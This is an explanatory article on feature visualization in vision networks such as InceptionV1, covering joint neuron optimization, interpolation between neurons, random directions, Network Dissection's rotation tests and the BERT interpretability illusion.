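# Visualizing neuron interactions: combined neurons, random directions and interpolation in feature visualization

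## The 2017 article and the question it raised about neurons

Feature visualization is a method for finding what a part of an artificial neural network responds to. A program generates an image and gradually adjusts it until the chosen part of the network responds strongly. A researcher then looks at the image. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, trace the method to Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, who introduced it in 2009 as activation maximization. At first researchers applied it mainly to single neurons, the small pattern detectors that make up a network.

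In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) asked whether single neurons are the right thing to look at. The article appeared on 7 November 2017 in Distill, a peer-reviewed online journal now closed to submissions. Most of it explains how to get clear pictures and avoid misleading ones. One short section, "Interaction between Neurons", covers combinations of neurons. Chris Olah drafted most of the text and explored how to blend one neuron's image into another's. Ludwig Schubert made the diagrams for that section, and Alexander Mordvintsev wrote the code used for all the experiments. Mordvintsev and Olah had already worked on DeepDream, a 2015 project which made hallucinatory pictures by exciting a whole layer of a network at once.

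### The network and its parts

The article studies one network, InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) designed it for that year's ImageNet competition and described it in *Going deeper with convolutions*. It won the classification task, which involved sorting photographs into 1,000 classes, some as similar as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog. The network takes in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and passes it through 22 layers with learned weights. Researchers usually group most of these into nine larger blocks, which they also call layers and label mixed3a to mixed5b. According to Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), the blog post that announced the article, the early layers detect edges, and later ones detect textures, patterns and then parts of objects.

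*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), a follow-up by members of the same group, explains that they used GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful, though they did not yet know why. InceptionV1 is therefore a favourable case for treating neurons as the units of a network, and a failure there is stronger evidence against that view than a failure in a less legible model. Researchers still study InceptionV1, for example in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025).

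Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new block of numbers. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* pictures this block as a cube, with two dimensions for position in the image and a third for the layer's detectors. Each number in the cube is an activation, which measures how strongly one detector responds at one position. Szegedy and colleagues give dimensions of 14 by 14 by 512 for mixed4a, so its 512 detectors, each applied at 196 positions, produce 100,352 activations for a single image.

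Researchers usually use "neuron" to mean one of the 512 detectors in such a network, though strictly the word can also mean one copy of a detector at one position. The copies of a detector share the same weights and together form a channel.

Suppose a layer has only four positions, one for each quarter of the picture, and two neurons, one that responds to stripes and one that responds to fur. For a photograph with a zebra in its lower half, the stripe neuron might have activations of 0, 0, 3 and 5 at the four positions, and the fur neuron 0, 0, 1 and 1. The stripe channel is then the list 0, 0, 3, 5, and its mean activation is 2.

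### From noise to a picture

That mean is the quantity that most of the article's images maximize. The general term for such a quantity is an objective, and this one is the channel objective. For a neuron *z* in a layer with *H* × *W* positions, and an image *I*, it is

J(I) = (1 / HW) × (sum of the activations of *z* at all positions)

The procedure then goes as follows.

1. Start from an image of random noise.
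2. Run the image through the network as far as the chosen layer and compute J.
3. Work backwards through the network to find the gradient, which gives, for every number in the image, how much J would change if that number rose slightly.
4. Change the image a little in the direction that raises J, and go back to step 2.

In its simplest form, the fourth step is I_new = I + ε × (gradient of J), where ε is a small step size. If brightening one pixel by a unit would raise J by 0.3 and brightening another would lower it by 0.1, then with ε at 0.05 the program brightens the first pixel by 0.015 and darkens the second by 0.005. It adjusts every other pixel by the same rule at the same time. Training a network uses the same calculus but, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, it changes the weights, whereas here the weights stay fixed and only the image changes. The process ends at a local peak of J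 or when the researcher stops it, so the final image may not be the best possible one.

The channel objective averages over all positions, so the program can raise it by repeating the same pattern everywhere, and the pictures tend to look like wallpaper. *Native Objectives*, part of the documentation for the later code library Lucent, contrasts this with an objective that covers only one position, which should produce a single instance of the pattern.

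Searching a collection for the photographs that excite a neuron most is simpler than optimizing an image, but a photograph contains many things at once. Nguyen and colleagues observe that if a neuron responds to a picture of a bird on a branch, one cannot tell whether the bird or the branch is responsible. In an optimized image, any structure is there because it raised the objective. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert also preferred optimization because it lets one ask how a generated image would have to change for another neuron to respond as well, which leads directly to their section on interaction.

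On its own, however, the procedure fills the image with fine, high-frequency noise that means nothing to a person but that the network responds to strongly. Nguyen and colleagues show such an image for the "bell pepper" output of another classifier, which labels the noise a bell pepper. The 2017 article connects these patterns with adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. Part of the cause seems to be the operations that shrink the image as it passes through the layers. They skip or discard positions, which leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert say they do not fully understand the rest.

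The first of their two remedies was to store the image differently. Instead of adjusting pixels, the program adjusts the strengths of waves of different frequencies that add up to the image (a Fourier representation), scaled so that all frequencies carry equal energy. It also separates out the colours, which rise and fall together in ordinary photographs. The objective and its peaks stay the same, but the direction of steepest ascent changes, and the climb favours fine noise less heavily. The three were not sure whether the new representation only speeds up the climb or also steers it towards different peaks.

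The second remedy was to disturb the image at random before every step. The program shifted it by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5 percent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. A noise pattern that works only when it lines up exactly with the network's grid loses its effect after these changes, but an eye or a patch of fur keeps its effect. Unless otherwise noted, the images in the article took 2,560 steps at a learning rate of 0.05 with Adam, a standard optimizer that adapts the step size for each variable.

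The random transformations used as a safeguard cut the score by more than half in an example from the tutorial for Lucid, the code library that accompanied the article. For unit 476 of mixed4a, the score reaches about 1,151 after 512 steps with the default transformations and about 2,420 without any. A high score is therefore a poor guide to whether a picture shows what the neuron responds to in real photographs, which matters when comparing the scores of different neurons or combinations.

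The basic recipe was still in use in 2025. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) describes it in much the same terms, as gradient ascent on the input. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses a stricter Fourier version, which fixes the strength of every frequency in advance and adjusts only the phases (where the crests of the waves fall). Its objective is the summed activation of several neurons.

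### The neuron for cats, foxes and cars

An optimized image shows one way to excite a neuron strongly, but there may be others. To find them, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert generated several images for the same neuron together and added a term to the objective that rewards differences between the images. For unit 143 of mixed4a, the image optimized without this term suggests a detector for the tops of dogs' heads, including the eyes. Some of the varied images have no eyes, so fur texture is a better description. The photographs that excite the neuron broadly fit this description, including one of a spoon with roughly the colour and texture of dog fur. Unit 9 of mixed5a turned out to respond to several kinds of ball.

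In both cases, the varied images still fit a single idea. The images for unit 55 of mixed4e do not, since they show cats, foxes and the bodies of cars.

The method could conceivably be at fault, since pushing the pictures to differ can add unrelated things to them, such as the stray eyes the article warns about. But Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) re-examined the same neuron in *Zoom In* and found much the same mixture of cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They also considered whether the neuron detects some subtle visual property that cats and cars share, but rejected this explanation because the pictures contain recognizable whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. They call a neuron that responds to several unrelated things polysemantic.

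The 2017 article infers from such examples that neurons "are not necessarily the right semantic units" for understanding a network. The cautious wording is appropriate, because one neuron is enough to refute the idea that every neuron stands for one thing but doesn't show how many are exceptions. The appendix to *Feature Visualization*, which has pictures for every channel, gives a rough impression. Neurons that react to unrelated concepts begin to appear in mixed4d, and many neurons in mixed4e react to more than one concept, though the concepts are usually still visually similar. Unit 55 looks like a striking case of something fairly common in the later layers.

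Another reason to look beyond single neurons is that InceptionV1 has to distinguish cats from cars, and a strong response from unit 55 doesn't show which of the two is in the picture. The information that later layers use to separate them must come at least partly from other neurons.

### Neurons as axes

The article treats combinations of neurons geometrically. In a layer with just two neurons, A and B, the activations at one position can be plotted as a point on graph paper, with A on the horizontal axis and B on the vertical. If A's activation is 3 and B's is 4, the point is (3, 4), which also defines an arrow, or vector, from the origin to that point. All the possible points together make up the layer's activation space. The mixed4d layer has 528 neurons, so its activation space has 528 axes and can't be drawn, but the arithmetic is the same.

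A direction in this space is a weighted combination of neurons. The direction (1, 0) is neuron A alone and (0, 1) is neuron B alone. These are the basis directions, which run along the axes. The direction (0.6, 0.8) mixes the two neurons. The layer's response along a direction is the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight. For the point (3, 4) and the direction (0.6, 0.8), the response is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. Feature visualization can use this sum as its objective, just as it can use a single neuron's activation, so it works for any direction.

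A mixed direction can be more informative than an axis. For example, suppose neuron A responds with 4 to both cats and cars, rather like unit 55, while neuron B responds with 4 to cars and 0 to cats. A cat then lands at (4, 0) and a car at (4, 4), so neuron A's response is the same for both. The direction (1, −1), which subtracts B from A, gives 4 for the cat and 0 for the car, so it detects cats alone, which no single neuron in the layer does.

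Because neurons are only some of the directions in activation space, it is not obvious why anyone should study them in particular. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert ask whether we should expect the basis directions, which correspond to individual neurons, to be more interpretable than other directions. The next layer takes weighted sums of the activations, so it can use a combination of neurons as easily as a single one. However, the network sets negative values to zero separately for each neuron, which treats the basis directions differently from the others.

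If the neuron axes are special, a researcher can catalogue what a network detects by going through its neurons one by one. Otherwise, the catalogue describes an arbitrary set of coordinates, and the meaningful directions could lie anywhere. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), a later article in the same line of work, compares neurons to the letters of the alphabet, which make up every English word but teach us less about what English can express than common words do.

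The 2017 article used three kinds of images to explore the question. Joint optimization generates one image that excites two neurons at once. For a random direction, the program assigns a random weight to every neuron in a layer and generates an image that excites the weighted combination. Interpolation produces a series of images in which the objective shifts step by step from one neuron to another.

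## Generating images for two neurons at once and for mixtures between them

To make one image for two neurons, the program adds their objectives and raises the total. If J_A is the channel objective for neuron A and J_B the one for neuron B, the joint objective for an image *I* is

J(I) = J_A(I) + J_B(I)

Everything else in the procedure stays the same. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so the image changes in whatever way raises the total fastest, even if that lowers one of the two scores.

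In *Feature Visualization*, adding a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron produces a black-and-white version of the mosaic. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert compare this with Word2Vec, which represents words as vectors, so that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands close to "queen". The comparison is loose, because word arithmetic gives a point that is matched to the nearest word in a fixed vocabulary, while adding two neurons sets a target and the program must then search for an image that meets it. If both neurons are in the same layer, their sum is also a direction in that layer's activation space, with equal weights on two axes. The program can also add neurons from different layers, but that sum is not a direction in any single layer's space.

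### How far one image can satisfy both neurons

A run published with Lucid combines unit 111 of mixed4b, labelled "large fluffy" in a code comment, with unit 476 of mixed4a, labelled "art". After 512 steps, the image for the fluffy neuron alone scores 791 and the image for the art neuron alone scores 1,147. The image for both scores 1,273, about 66 percent of the 1,938 that the two separate scores add up to.

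Some shortfall is expected. The joint score cannot exceed the sum of the separate maxima of J_A and J_B, and it equals that sum only if a single image maximizes both. The figure of 66 percent suggests that this pair has no such image, but it supports little more than that, because the scores of 791 and 1,147 are the values two runs had reached when they stopped, not true maxima. In other published runs of the same length, the art neuron alone reached 1,235 and 1,281, so chance and small differences in settings can change a score by more than a tenth.

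The total also doesn't show how much each neuron contributes. Reusing the art image would have scored 59 percent of the separate total even if the fluffy neuron had not responded at all. The joint image may therefore activate the art neuron much more than the fluffy one.

In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks via deep generator networks* (2016), Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues had already found that one neuron often dominated the search when they simply added a second neuron's objective. To counter this, they included a penalty that grows with the gap between the two activations. Activations of 10 and 2 have the same sum as 6 and 6, but the penalty gives the uneven pair a lower score. They used the resulting images partly as art and partly to find new facets of what each neuron detects.

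*Optimizing For Possible Feature Combinations in Discriminative Vision Models* (Hamblin, Alvarez and Konkle, 2024) uses joint optimization to test more systematically which combinations a classifier such as InceptionV1 can represent, including ones that are rare or absent in photographs. It starts with a picture of a "broccoli elephant", made by an image generator, which people recognize as both broccoli and an elephant.

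For each pair of neurons, the experiment first optimized an image for each neuron alone and used the two scores to set the scale. It then targeted 60 different proportions of the two activations, including negative ones, with five random starts for each. The objective multiplies the response along the target direction by the fourth power of the cosine of the angle between the actual and intended mixtures. If the target is an equal mixture, scaled activations of (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) have the same sum, but the balanced pair scores four times as high under this objective, so activating one neuron alone is no longer as good as activating both.

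Two neurons in an early layer respond to gratings (parallel stripes) in opposite orientations, and the program could hardly activate both at once. It had no such difficulty with other pairs that rarely respond to the same photographs. Hamblin and colleagues also compared two pairs whose activations on photographs had zero correlation. In one pair, increasing one neuron's activation reduced the other's proportionally, while in the other pair the two neurons could be activated together with almost no trade-off. Correlations measured on photographs therefore do not determine whether one image can strongly activate both neurons. The failures are weaker evidence than the successes, since a suitable image may exist that the five searches did not find.

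### Blending in the picture and in the network

An image can get a high joint score without blending the two neurons' features. The channel objective averages over positions, so the program can activate one neuron on the left of the image and the other on the right. In the earlier example of a layer with four positions, a stripe neuron and a fur neuron, suppose the stripe activations are 10, 10, 0, 0 and the fur activations are 0, 0, 10, 10. Each mean is 5, and the joint score is 10. Striped fur that gives both neurons an activation of 5 at every position also scores 10. Because the scores are the same, only looking at the image shows which of the two the program has produced.

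The black-and-white mosaic is a favourable example because a patch can be both colourless and tiled. Two objects, such as a dog's head and a car wheel, compete for space. An objective that covers one position, which Lucent places at the centre by default, makes it harder to keep the objects apart, but still possible, because one position in a middle layer depends on a sizeable region of the image.

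A joint image is not evidence that two neurons interact inside the network, although the 2017 article calls its section on these images "Interaction between Neurons". Neurons in the same layer do not feed into one another, and the objective uses only activations in the chosen layers, so later layers do not affect the image. The black-and-white mosaic would look the same even if no later neuron used both signals together.

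Researchers have to look at a network's weights or change its activations to find out whether it combines neurons. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) looked at the weights of CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with captions. CLIP's image side has dozens of emotion neurons, far fewer than English has words for emotions. For sentences such as "I feel bored", they calculated how much each image neuron contributes to a match, using a statistical method that keeps only a few neurons per emotion. "Bored" came out as relaxed plus grumpy, "jealous" as success plus grumpy, and "intimate" as soft smile plus heart minus sick.

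These combinations are weighted lists of neurons rather than jointly optimized images, but unlike the images, they come with a test. Goh and colleagues artificially raised the activation of the strongest neuron for each emotion while CLIP processed a blank image, and the match with the emotion word rose. This is direct evidence that the model uses the neuron in this way, although the test covers only one neuron per combination and the team had removed some neurons from the lists by hand.

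OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, a summary of the same research, says the concepts form a "simple algebra" that is almost linear, and also compares it to Word2Vec. The algebra failed for San Francisco. CLIP can often recognize that a photograph was taken there, but the researchers found neither a San Francisco neuron nor a simple sum such as "California" plus "city".

More recently, *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* reversed the order of the 2017 experiment. It first identifies the neurons that contribute to a particular prediction, then generates one image for their summed activations. This gives a better reason for choosing the combination, but one neuron can still dominate the image because the activations are simply added.

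### Shifting the weight from one neuron to the other

A joint image shows one mixture. Interpolation produces a series of them by changing the weights in steps:

J_t(I) = (1 − t) × J_A(I) + t × J_B(I)

At t = 0 the objective includes only neuron A, and at t = 1 only neuron B. A published Lucid example interpolates between units 476 and 460 of mixed4a in five images, with weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 on unit 476. In the second image, the art-like pattern of unit 476 begins to include ovals.

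Both neurons are in the same layer, so each image corresponds to a direction in that layer's activation space. At t = 0.25 the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and the direction is arctan(0.25 / 0.75), or about 18°, from the first neuron's axis. At t = 0.5 the angle is 45°, and at t = 0.75 it is about 72°. Equal steps in weight therefore produce unequal steps in angle, which are larger in the middle of the series than at its ends. Equal weights also don't guarantee equal influence. In this example, unit 460 alone reached 1,673 and unit 476 only 1,281, so at t = 0.5 the program can probably raise the combined score more through unit 460. Hamblin and colleagues avoided this problem when they scaled each neuron by its own best score.

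To interpolate between two neurons, the program searches for a new image at each weighting of the two, and it can produce shapes that appear in neither end picture. This differs from fading one finished picture into the other. A network is not linear, so the average of two images does not usually produce the average of their activations. A half-transparent eye over a half-transparent swirl, for example, might excite neither neuron much.

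Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert compare the series to a walk through the latent space of a generative model, the space of codes from which it produces images. A generative model has learned from examples to turn every code into an image, and neighbouring codes usually give similar images. But the frames of a basic interpolation have no such connection, because each comes from a separate search that starts from its own noise.

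### Keeping landmarks in the same place

The channel objective gives nearly the same score wherever an eye appears in the image, so the initial noise largely determines its position. An eye in the upper left of one frame may therefore appear in the lower right of the next, and even frames with identical objectives have different layouts. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (Mordvintsev, Pezzotti and colleagues, 2018) points out that these differences in layout can obscure the smaller differences caused by the change in weights.

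Their remedy was to let the frames share part of the numbers that define them. Frame *i* is

P_i = σ(P_unique,i + P_shared)

P_unique,i belongs to frame i alone, P_shared is common to all frames, and σ is the logistic sigmoid, which maps any number to the range 0 to 1 so that it can serve as a brightness. If the shared value for a pixel is 2 and the unique values in three frames are −0.5, 0 and 0.5, the pixel's brightness is about 0.82, 0.88 and 0.92, so it is bright in every frame but can still vary a little. The shared part usually has a lower resolution, so it mainly fixes the broad layout, while the unique parts supply the detail.

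Mordvintsev and colleagues explain the effect with a toy problem, in which two numbers *x* and *y* must each minimize

L(z) = (z² − 1)²

This loss is zero at z = 1 and z = −1, with a local maximum at z = 0. The pair therefore has four solutions: (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Independent searches from random starting points end with matching signs about half the time.

If *x* starts at 0.5 and *y* at −0.1, and each is optimized separately, *x* slides to 1 and *y* to −1. When x = u + s and y = v + s, where *s* is shared, both end at 1. The slope is steep at *x* but nearly flat at *y*, which is close to the top of the hump, so *s* rises and carries *y* over the hump. All four solutions still exist and are as good as before, but more starting points lead to the two where *x* and *y* match. In the same way, a shared parameterization makes aligned frames more likely without changing the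 objective.

The interpolations in the 2017 article also use an alignment term, which rewards neighbouring frames for having similar activations in chosen layers. The Lucid example applies it to mixed3b and mixed4a with a weight of 0.1. The term changes the objective because each frame now depends partly on its neighbours, so the comments in the code describe the step as mostly aesthetic. According to the Lucent documentation, the shared parameterization works so well alone that the alignment term "may just be obsolete".

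Both aids make the series smooth, so its smoothness is not evidence that the network represents a continuous range between the two neurons, or that the neurons are related. One Lucid run forced all six frames to be the same image, which made the series perfectly smooth but uninformative about the transition. Its total score was 6,464, which is 87 percent of the 7,414 reached by a run for the same two neurons with both shared and separate parts. It would be more informative to measure both neurons' activations in every frame and to repeat the series from several starting points without the aids.

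### Can synthetic images be trusted?

Even a well-aligned picture may poorly reflect how the neurons respond to photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) showed how large this mismatch can be by building networks that produce deliberately false visualizations.

In one experiment, researchers altered the last layer of InceptionV1, which has one unit per class. To make a feather unit's visualization look like a donut unit's, for example, they added a circuit with a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from synthetic images with 99.49 percent accuracy. The circuit passes on only the feather signal for photographs and only the donut signal for synthetic images. Feature visualization therefore produces donuts, although the unit still detects feathers in photographs. Altering the whole layer this way lowered the network's ImageNet accuracy only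 from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. The same method can make a unit's visualization show the Mona Lisa. A second method, which needs no classifier, gave all 512 units in one layer of another network nearly identical visualizations and left its accuracy unchanged.

The 2017 article used an unmodified InceptionV1, so these experiments show only that such a mismatch is possible. Geirhos and colleagues therefore tested an unmodified InceptionV1 too. They generated an image for each class and compared its activations, layer by layer, with those of photographs of the same class. In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the generated image's activations were about as different from those of the same-class photographs as the activations of photographs from other classes were. The similarity rose only in the last third. This result is more troubling because the neurons in the joint images and interpolations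 come from the middle of the network. However, the test used images generated for last-layer units, so it does not measure how faithful an image generated for a mixed4a neuron is.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that someone who knows only a function's highest and lowest points, and that the function is a neural network, has no guarantee of predicting its other values better than by always guessing the midpoint. This is because two functions can share those points and still differ everywhere else. The theorem covers the worst case, and real visualizations may often do better. They advise using visualizations to explore ideas rather than to confirm them, and always together with other evidence such as real images.

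That advice can be hard to follow for combined neurons, since few or no photographs may strongly excite both, but it is always possible to generate the image several times. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applied the technique to a model of responses in the human brain. For a region known to respond to faces, every run produced a face-like picture, but the one with the highest activation was not clearly the most face-like. The paper recommends choosing among several runs by eye. Using several runs guards against relying on one odd result, but choosing by eye makes it easier to pick the picture one expected.

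Newer methods are designed to produce more natural images. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts an image until the activations it causes in several layers have the same distribution as those from real reference images, such as the image patches that most excite the neuron. It does this instead of maximizing activation, and gives more weight to activations that matter for the chosen neuron. Changing those weights also allows it to depict a direction made of several neurons.

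A separate CLIP model classified the class pictures to test whether they were recognizable. For one standard network, it identified the correct class for 67 percent of VITAL's images and 69 percent of real photographs, but only 7 percent of the images from the Fourier method that the 2017 article introduced. In a study, 58 participants also rated VITAL's images higher, and their descriptions of these images were closer to the correct class.

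The improvement in legibility is large. Faithfulness is harder to judge from the user study, because participants in one task assessed how well a picture matched the real images that most excite a neuron, and VITAL builds its pictures to resemble those images. For a pair of neurons that never respond together in the data, there would be no suitable reference images.

User tests can also mislead when participants can answer by elimination. In a common format, participants see images that strongly excite a neuron and images that barely do, then choose which of two new images contains the feature. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) describes a trial in which the weakly exciting images make it obvious that the neuron does not detect corn, so a participant can rule out the corn picture and answer correctly without knowing what the neuron does detect. As a control, the researchers replaced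 the strongly exciting images with uninformative ones. If the format measured only understanding, participants should then do no better than chance.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, set out the trade-off between natural and strongly exciting images mathematically. Instead of a single best image, they look for a whole distribution of images:

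q(x) ∝ p(x) × exp(β × s(x))

Here p(x) is the probability of image *x* among natural images, s(x) is the activation of interest, and β sets how much the activation counts. At β = 0, the samples are ordinary natural images. At β = 1, each increase of 2 in activation makes an image about 7.4 times as likely relative to its natural frequency. They prove that, among all distributions with a given average activation, this one is closest to natural images by a standard measure (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). They draw samples with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and test the method on features of the vision model DINOv3.

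A weighted sum of two neurons' activations could also serve as s(x) in the formula, and an interpolation would then be a series of distributions. But if a combination hardly ever occurs in nature, such as a broccoli elephant, p(x) is close to zero for it, which makes samples of it unlikely. Generating it would need a large β, which brings back the risk of unnatural images that the method is meant to reduce.

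## Testing neurons against random directions

A clear image for a neuron is evidence that the neuron is special only if other directions in the same layer give worse images. Random directions are the natural comparison because nobody chose them for their meaning.

In the code published with the 2017 article, a random direction in mixed4d is a list of 528 weights, one per neuron, drawn from a standard normal distribution. The program changes the image to increase the response along this direction, which is the dot product h · v of the activations h at one position and the weights v. About half of the weights are negative, and for those neurons the response rises when the activation falls. The largest weight is usually about 3.2 in absolute value and the vector's length is about 23, so even the nearest neuron's axis is typically about 82° away. A random direction mixes all the neurons in the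 layer, while the joint images use sums of two neurons.

This objective has a weakness, since an image can score well by producing large activations that point only roughly along v. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* uses a variant:

(h · v)^(n+1) / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)^n

Here ‖h‖ and ‖v‖ are the lengths of the two vectors. Because h · v divided by both lengths is the cosine of the angle between them, the formula multiplies the ordinary response by the cosine n times. If v = (0.6, 0.8), the activations (10, 0) give a response of 6, while (3, 4) give only 5 even though they point exactly along v. With n = 2, the first score falls to 6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 2.16 and the second stays at 5. Doubling h doubles the score for any n, but a larger n penalizes misalignment more. Hamblin and colleagues used an objective of the same form, with n = 4, for pairs of neurons.

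In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of the language model Qwen3.6-27B to write text for any direction in the original model's activation space. They rewarded it only for the cosine between the text's activation and the direction, which ignores the activation's size. They tested 334 directions built to represent known concepts by having a second model pick the right concept from ten candidates. It succeeded 96 percent of the time with eight generated texts and 61 percent with the best passages from a collection of 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Because these directions were built to have a meaning, the result is little evidence of how often random directions have one.

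### Looking at the top images

The comparison with random directions is older than the 2017 article. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, used photographs and scanned digits instead of optimized images. For a neuron *i*, they looked for the images *x* in a held-out set that maximize

⟨φ(x), e_i⟩

where φ(x) is the layer's activation vector and e_i is the direction of neuron *i* alone. They then replaced e_i with a random direction v and looked again. They did this for a small network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and for AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition.

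In both networks, the top images for a random direction resembled each other about as much as the top images for a neuron did. One MNIST neuron seemed to respond to a round stroke at the bottom of a digit, and one random direction seemed to respond to a loop at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the "natural basis is not better than a random basis" for inspecting a layer, and that the meaning lies in the space as a whole.

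They judged the images by eye and reported no ratings or counts. They also did not compare them with randomly chosen images, which matters with MNIST because it has only ten digits. If the top images for a direction are nearly all 2s, they will share a loop or a slanting stroke, whether or not the direction represents that feature. They warn that this kind of analysis does not explain how the network behaves on the remaining inputs.

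### Rotating a whole layer

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced judgement by eye with a count. They assembled a dataset called Broden, in which people or programs had labelled images with 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, objects and scenes. Most labels mark the exact pixels a concept covers. The method then treats each neuron as a possible detector of one of those concepts.

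1. Record the neuron's activation at every position in every image, and set a threshold that only the top 0.5 percent of these activations exceed.
2. Enlarge each activation map to the size of its image and mark the regions above the threshold.
3. For each concept, divide the area where the marked and labelled regions overlap by the total area that the two cover together, adding up over the dataset. This ratio is the intersection over union, or IoU.
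4. Count the neuron as a detector for its best-matching concept if the IoU is above 0.04.

For example, if a neuron marks 1,000 pixels, the label "dog" covers 1,500 and they share 500, the IoU is 500 / 2,000 = 0.25. The threshold of 0.04 is low, since two regions of equal size pass it if they share about 8 percent of their area. Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but left the ranking of networks stable.

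Bau and colleagues tested for special axes using the 256 neurons of conv5, the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognize places. They applied a random rotation Q to the layer's activation space, so each new unit was a weighted sum of all 256 neurons. A rotation loses no information because it can be reversed. In a layer with two neurons, for example, a 45° turn changes the activations (3, 4) into about (4.95, 0.71), and turning back recovers the original pair. A network that undoes the rotation before its next layer therefore gives the same outputs as the original.

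The rotated units matched 80 percent fewer concepts than the neurons did. If meaningful directions were common everywhere, they should have matched about as many. When the axes were rotated only partway towards Q, the number of matched concepts fell further as the rotation grew. Bau (2017), in a blog post also called *Network Dissection*, described interpretability as "not isotropic in representation space", meaning that it differs by direction, and said that this contradicted the prevailing view.

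In an extended version of the work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) tested whether the rotated layer was harder for a network to use. They froze the lower layers of an AlexNet and retrained the top ones from scratch, once on the original activations and once on rotated ones. Accuracy rose from 50.3 percent to 51.9 percent without the rotation and to 51.7 percent with it. The rotation therefore barely affected accuracy, although it removed most of the matches with human concepts. They also repeated the full rotation ten times each on networks trained on places and on ImageNet objects. The number of detectors fell in both, and fell further in the places network, which had more to begin with.

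Neurons line up with concepts better in some networks than in others. When Zhou and colleagues added batch normalization, which rescales activations during training, accuracy rose from 50.0 to 50.5 percent but the number of detectors dropped considerably. They guessed that the rescaling makes it easier for the axes to rotate as the network learns.

The 80 percent figure counts distinct concepts, so ten rotated units that all match "sky" add only one to the total, and the share of units with some match may have fallen less. The count also depends on the vocabulary, so a unit that responds to something absent from Broden scores badly even if a person would understand it at once. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* similarly objects that the method treats agreement with labelled concepts as equivalent to being understandable to people. In the human check by Bau and colleagues, raters accepted the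 automatic label for 71 percent of the conv5 neurons that people could interpret, and a human-written description for 91 percent.

However, the limited vocabulary affects both neurons and rotated units, so it could explain the whole drop only if random directions represented clear but unlabelled properties much more often than neurons do. The experiment doesn't rule this out, but it seems less likely than the simpler explanation that the neurons fit the concepts better.

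### How both results can be right

*Feature Visualization* reports that random directions "often seem interpretable, but at a lower rate than basis directions", which Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert considered broadly consistent with both studies. They were summarizing their experience and gave no rates. The article shows photographs and optimized images for its random directions, but according to the caption, these directions were hand-picked for interpretability. The pictures therefore show that some random directions look meaningful, but not how many.

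The two earlier studies disagree less than they seem to, because they measured different things. Szegedy and colleagues checked whether the few images with the highest activations resemble each other. The other study measured IoU, which also drops when a unit responds to things other than the concept or misses most examples of it. For example, the top images for one rotated unit in the extended paper make it look like a consistent head detector, but its IoU over the whole dataset is lower than that of the best single neuron for heads.

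For example, suppose a layer has four neurons, the random direction is v = (0.8, 0.5, 0.3, −0.1), and each image activates only one neuron, with a strength from 0 to 10. The first neuron responds to heads, the second to wheels and the third to lettering. An image of a head can score up to 8, a wheel up to 5 and lettering up to 3, while the fourth neuron can only lower the score. Every image that scores above 5 therefore shows a head, and someone who looks only at the highest-scoring images will conclude that v detects heads.

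Further down, the list is mixed. If the four neurons are active equally often and all strengths are equally common, heads make up 71 percent of the images that score above 4, 61 percent of those above 3 and 45 percent of those above 2. A score of 2 could come from a head at strength 2.5, a wheel at 4 or lettering at about 6.7. An optimized image would have the same defect as the top photographs, because the program would draw the strongest head it could.

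In a real layer, one neuron rarely dominates a random direction so clearly. With 528 random weights, the second largest is typically about nine tenths of the largest, so several unrelated neurons can have similarly large weights. That may be why random directions seem meaningful less often than neurons do. When a random direction does look clear, it may be because one neuron has unusually strong activations or because similar images activate many of the same neurons.

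The most strongly activating images can also fail to reveal a bias that a model is known to have. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) describes such a case, in which images from the middle of the activation range revealed the bias.

### The same trap in language models

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) added the control that the 2013 comparison lacked. They took 25 neurons and 33 random directions in the final layer of BERT, a language model from Google, and collected the ten sentences that scored highest on each. They also drew 29 sets of ten sentences at random. Two people looked for a pattern in each set without knowing whether its sentences were top-scoring or random.

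| Source of the ten sentences | Sets in which both people found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Neurons | 20 of 25 (80 percent) |
| Random directions | 27 of 33 (82 percent) |
| Random sentences | 4 of 29 (14 percent) |

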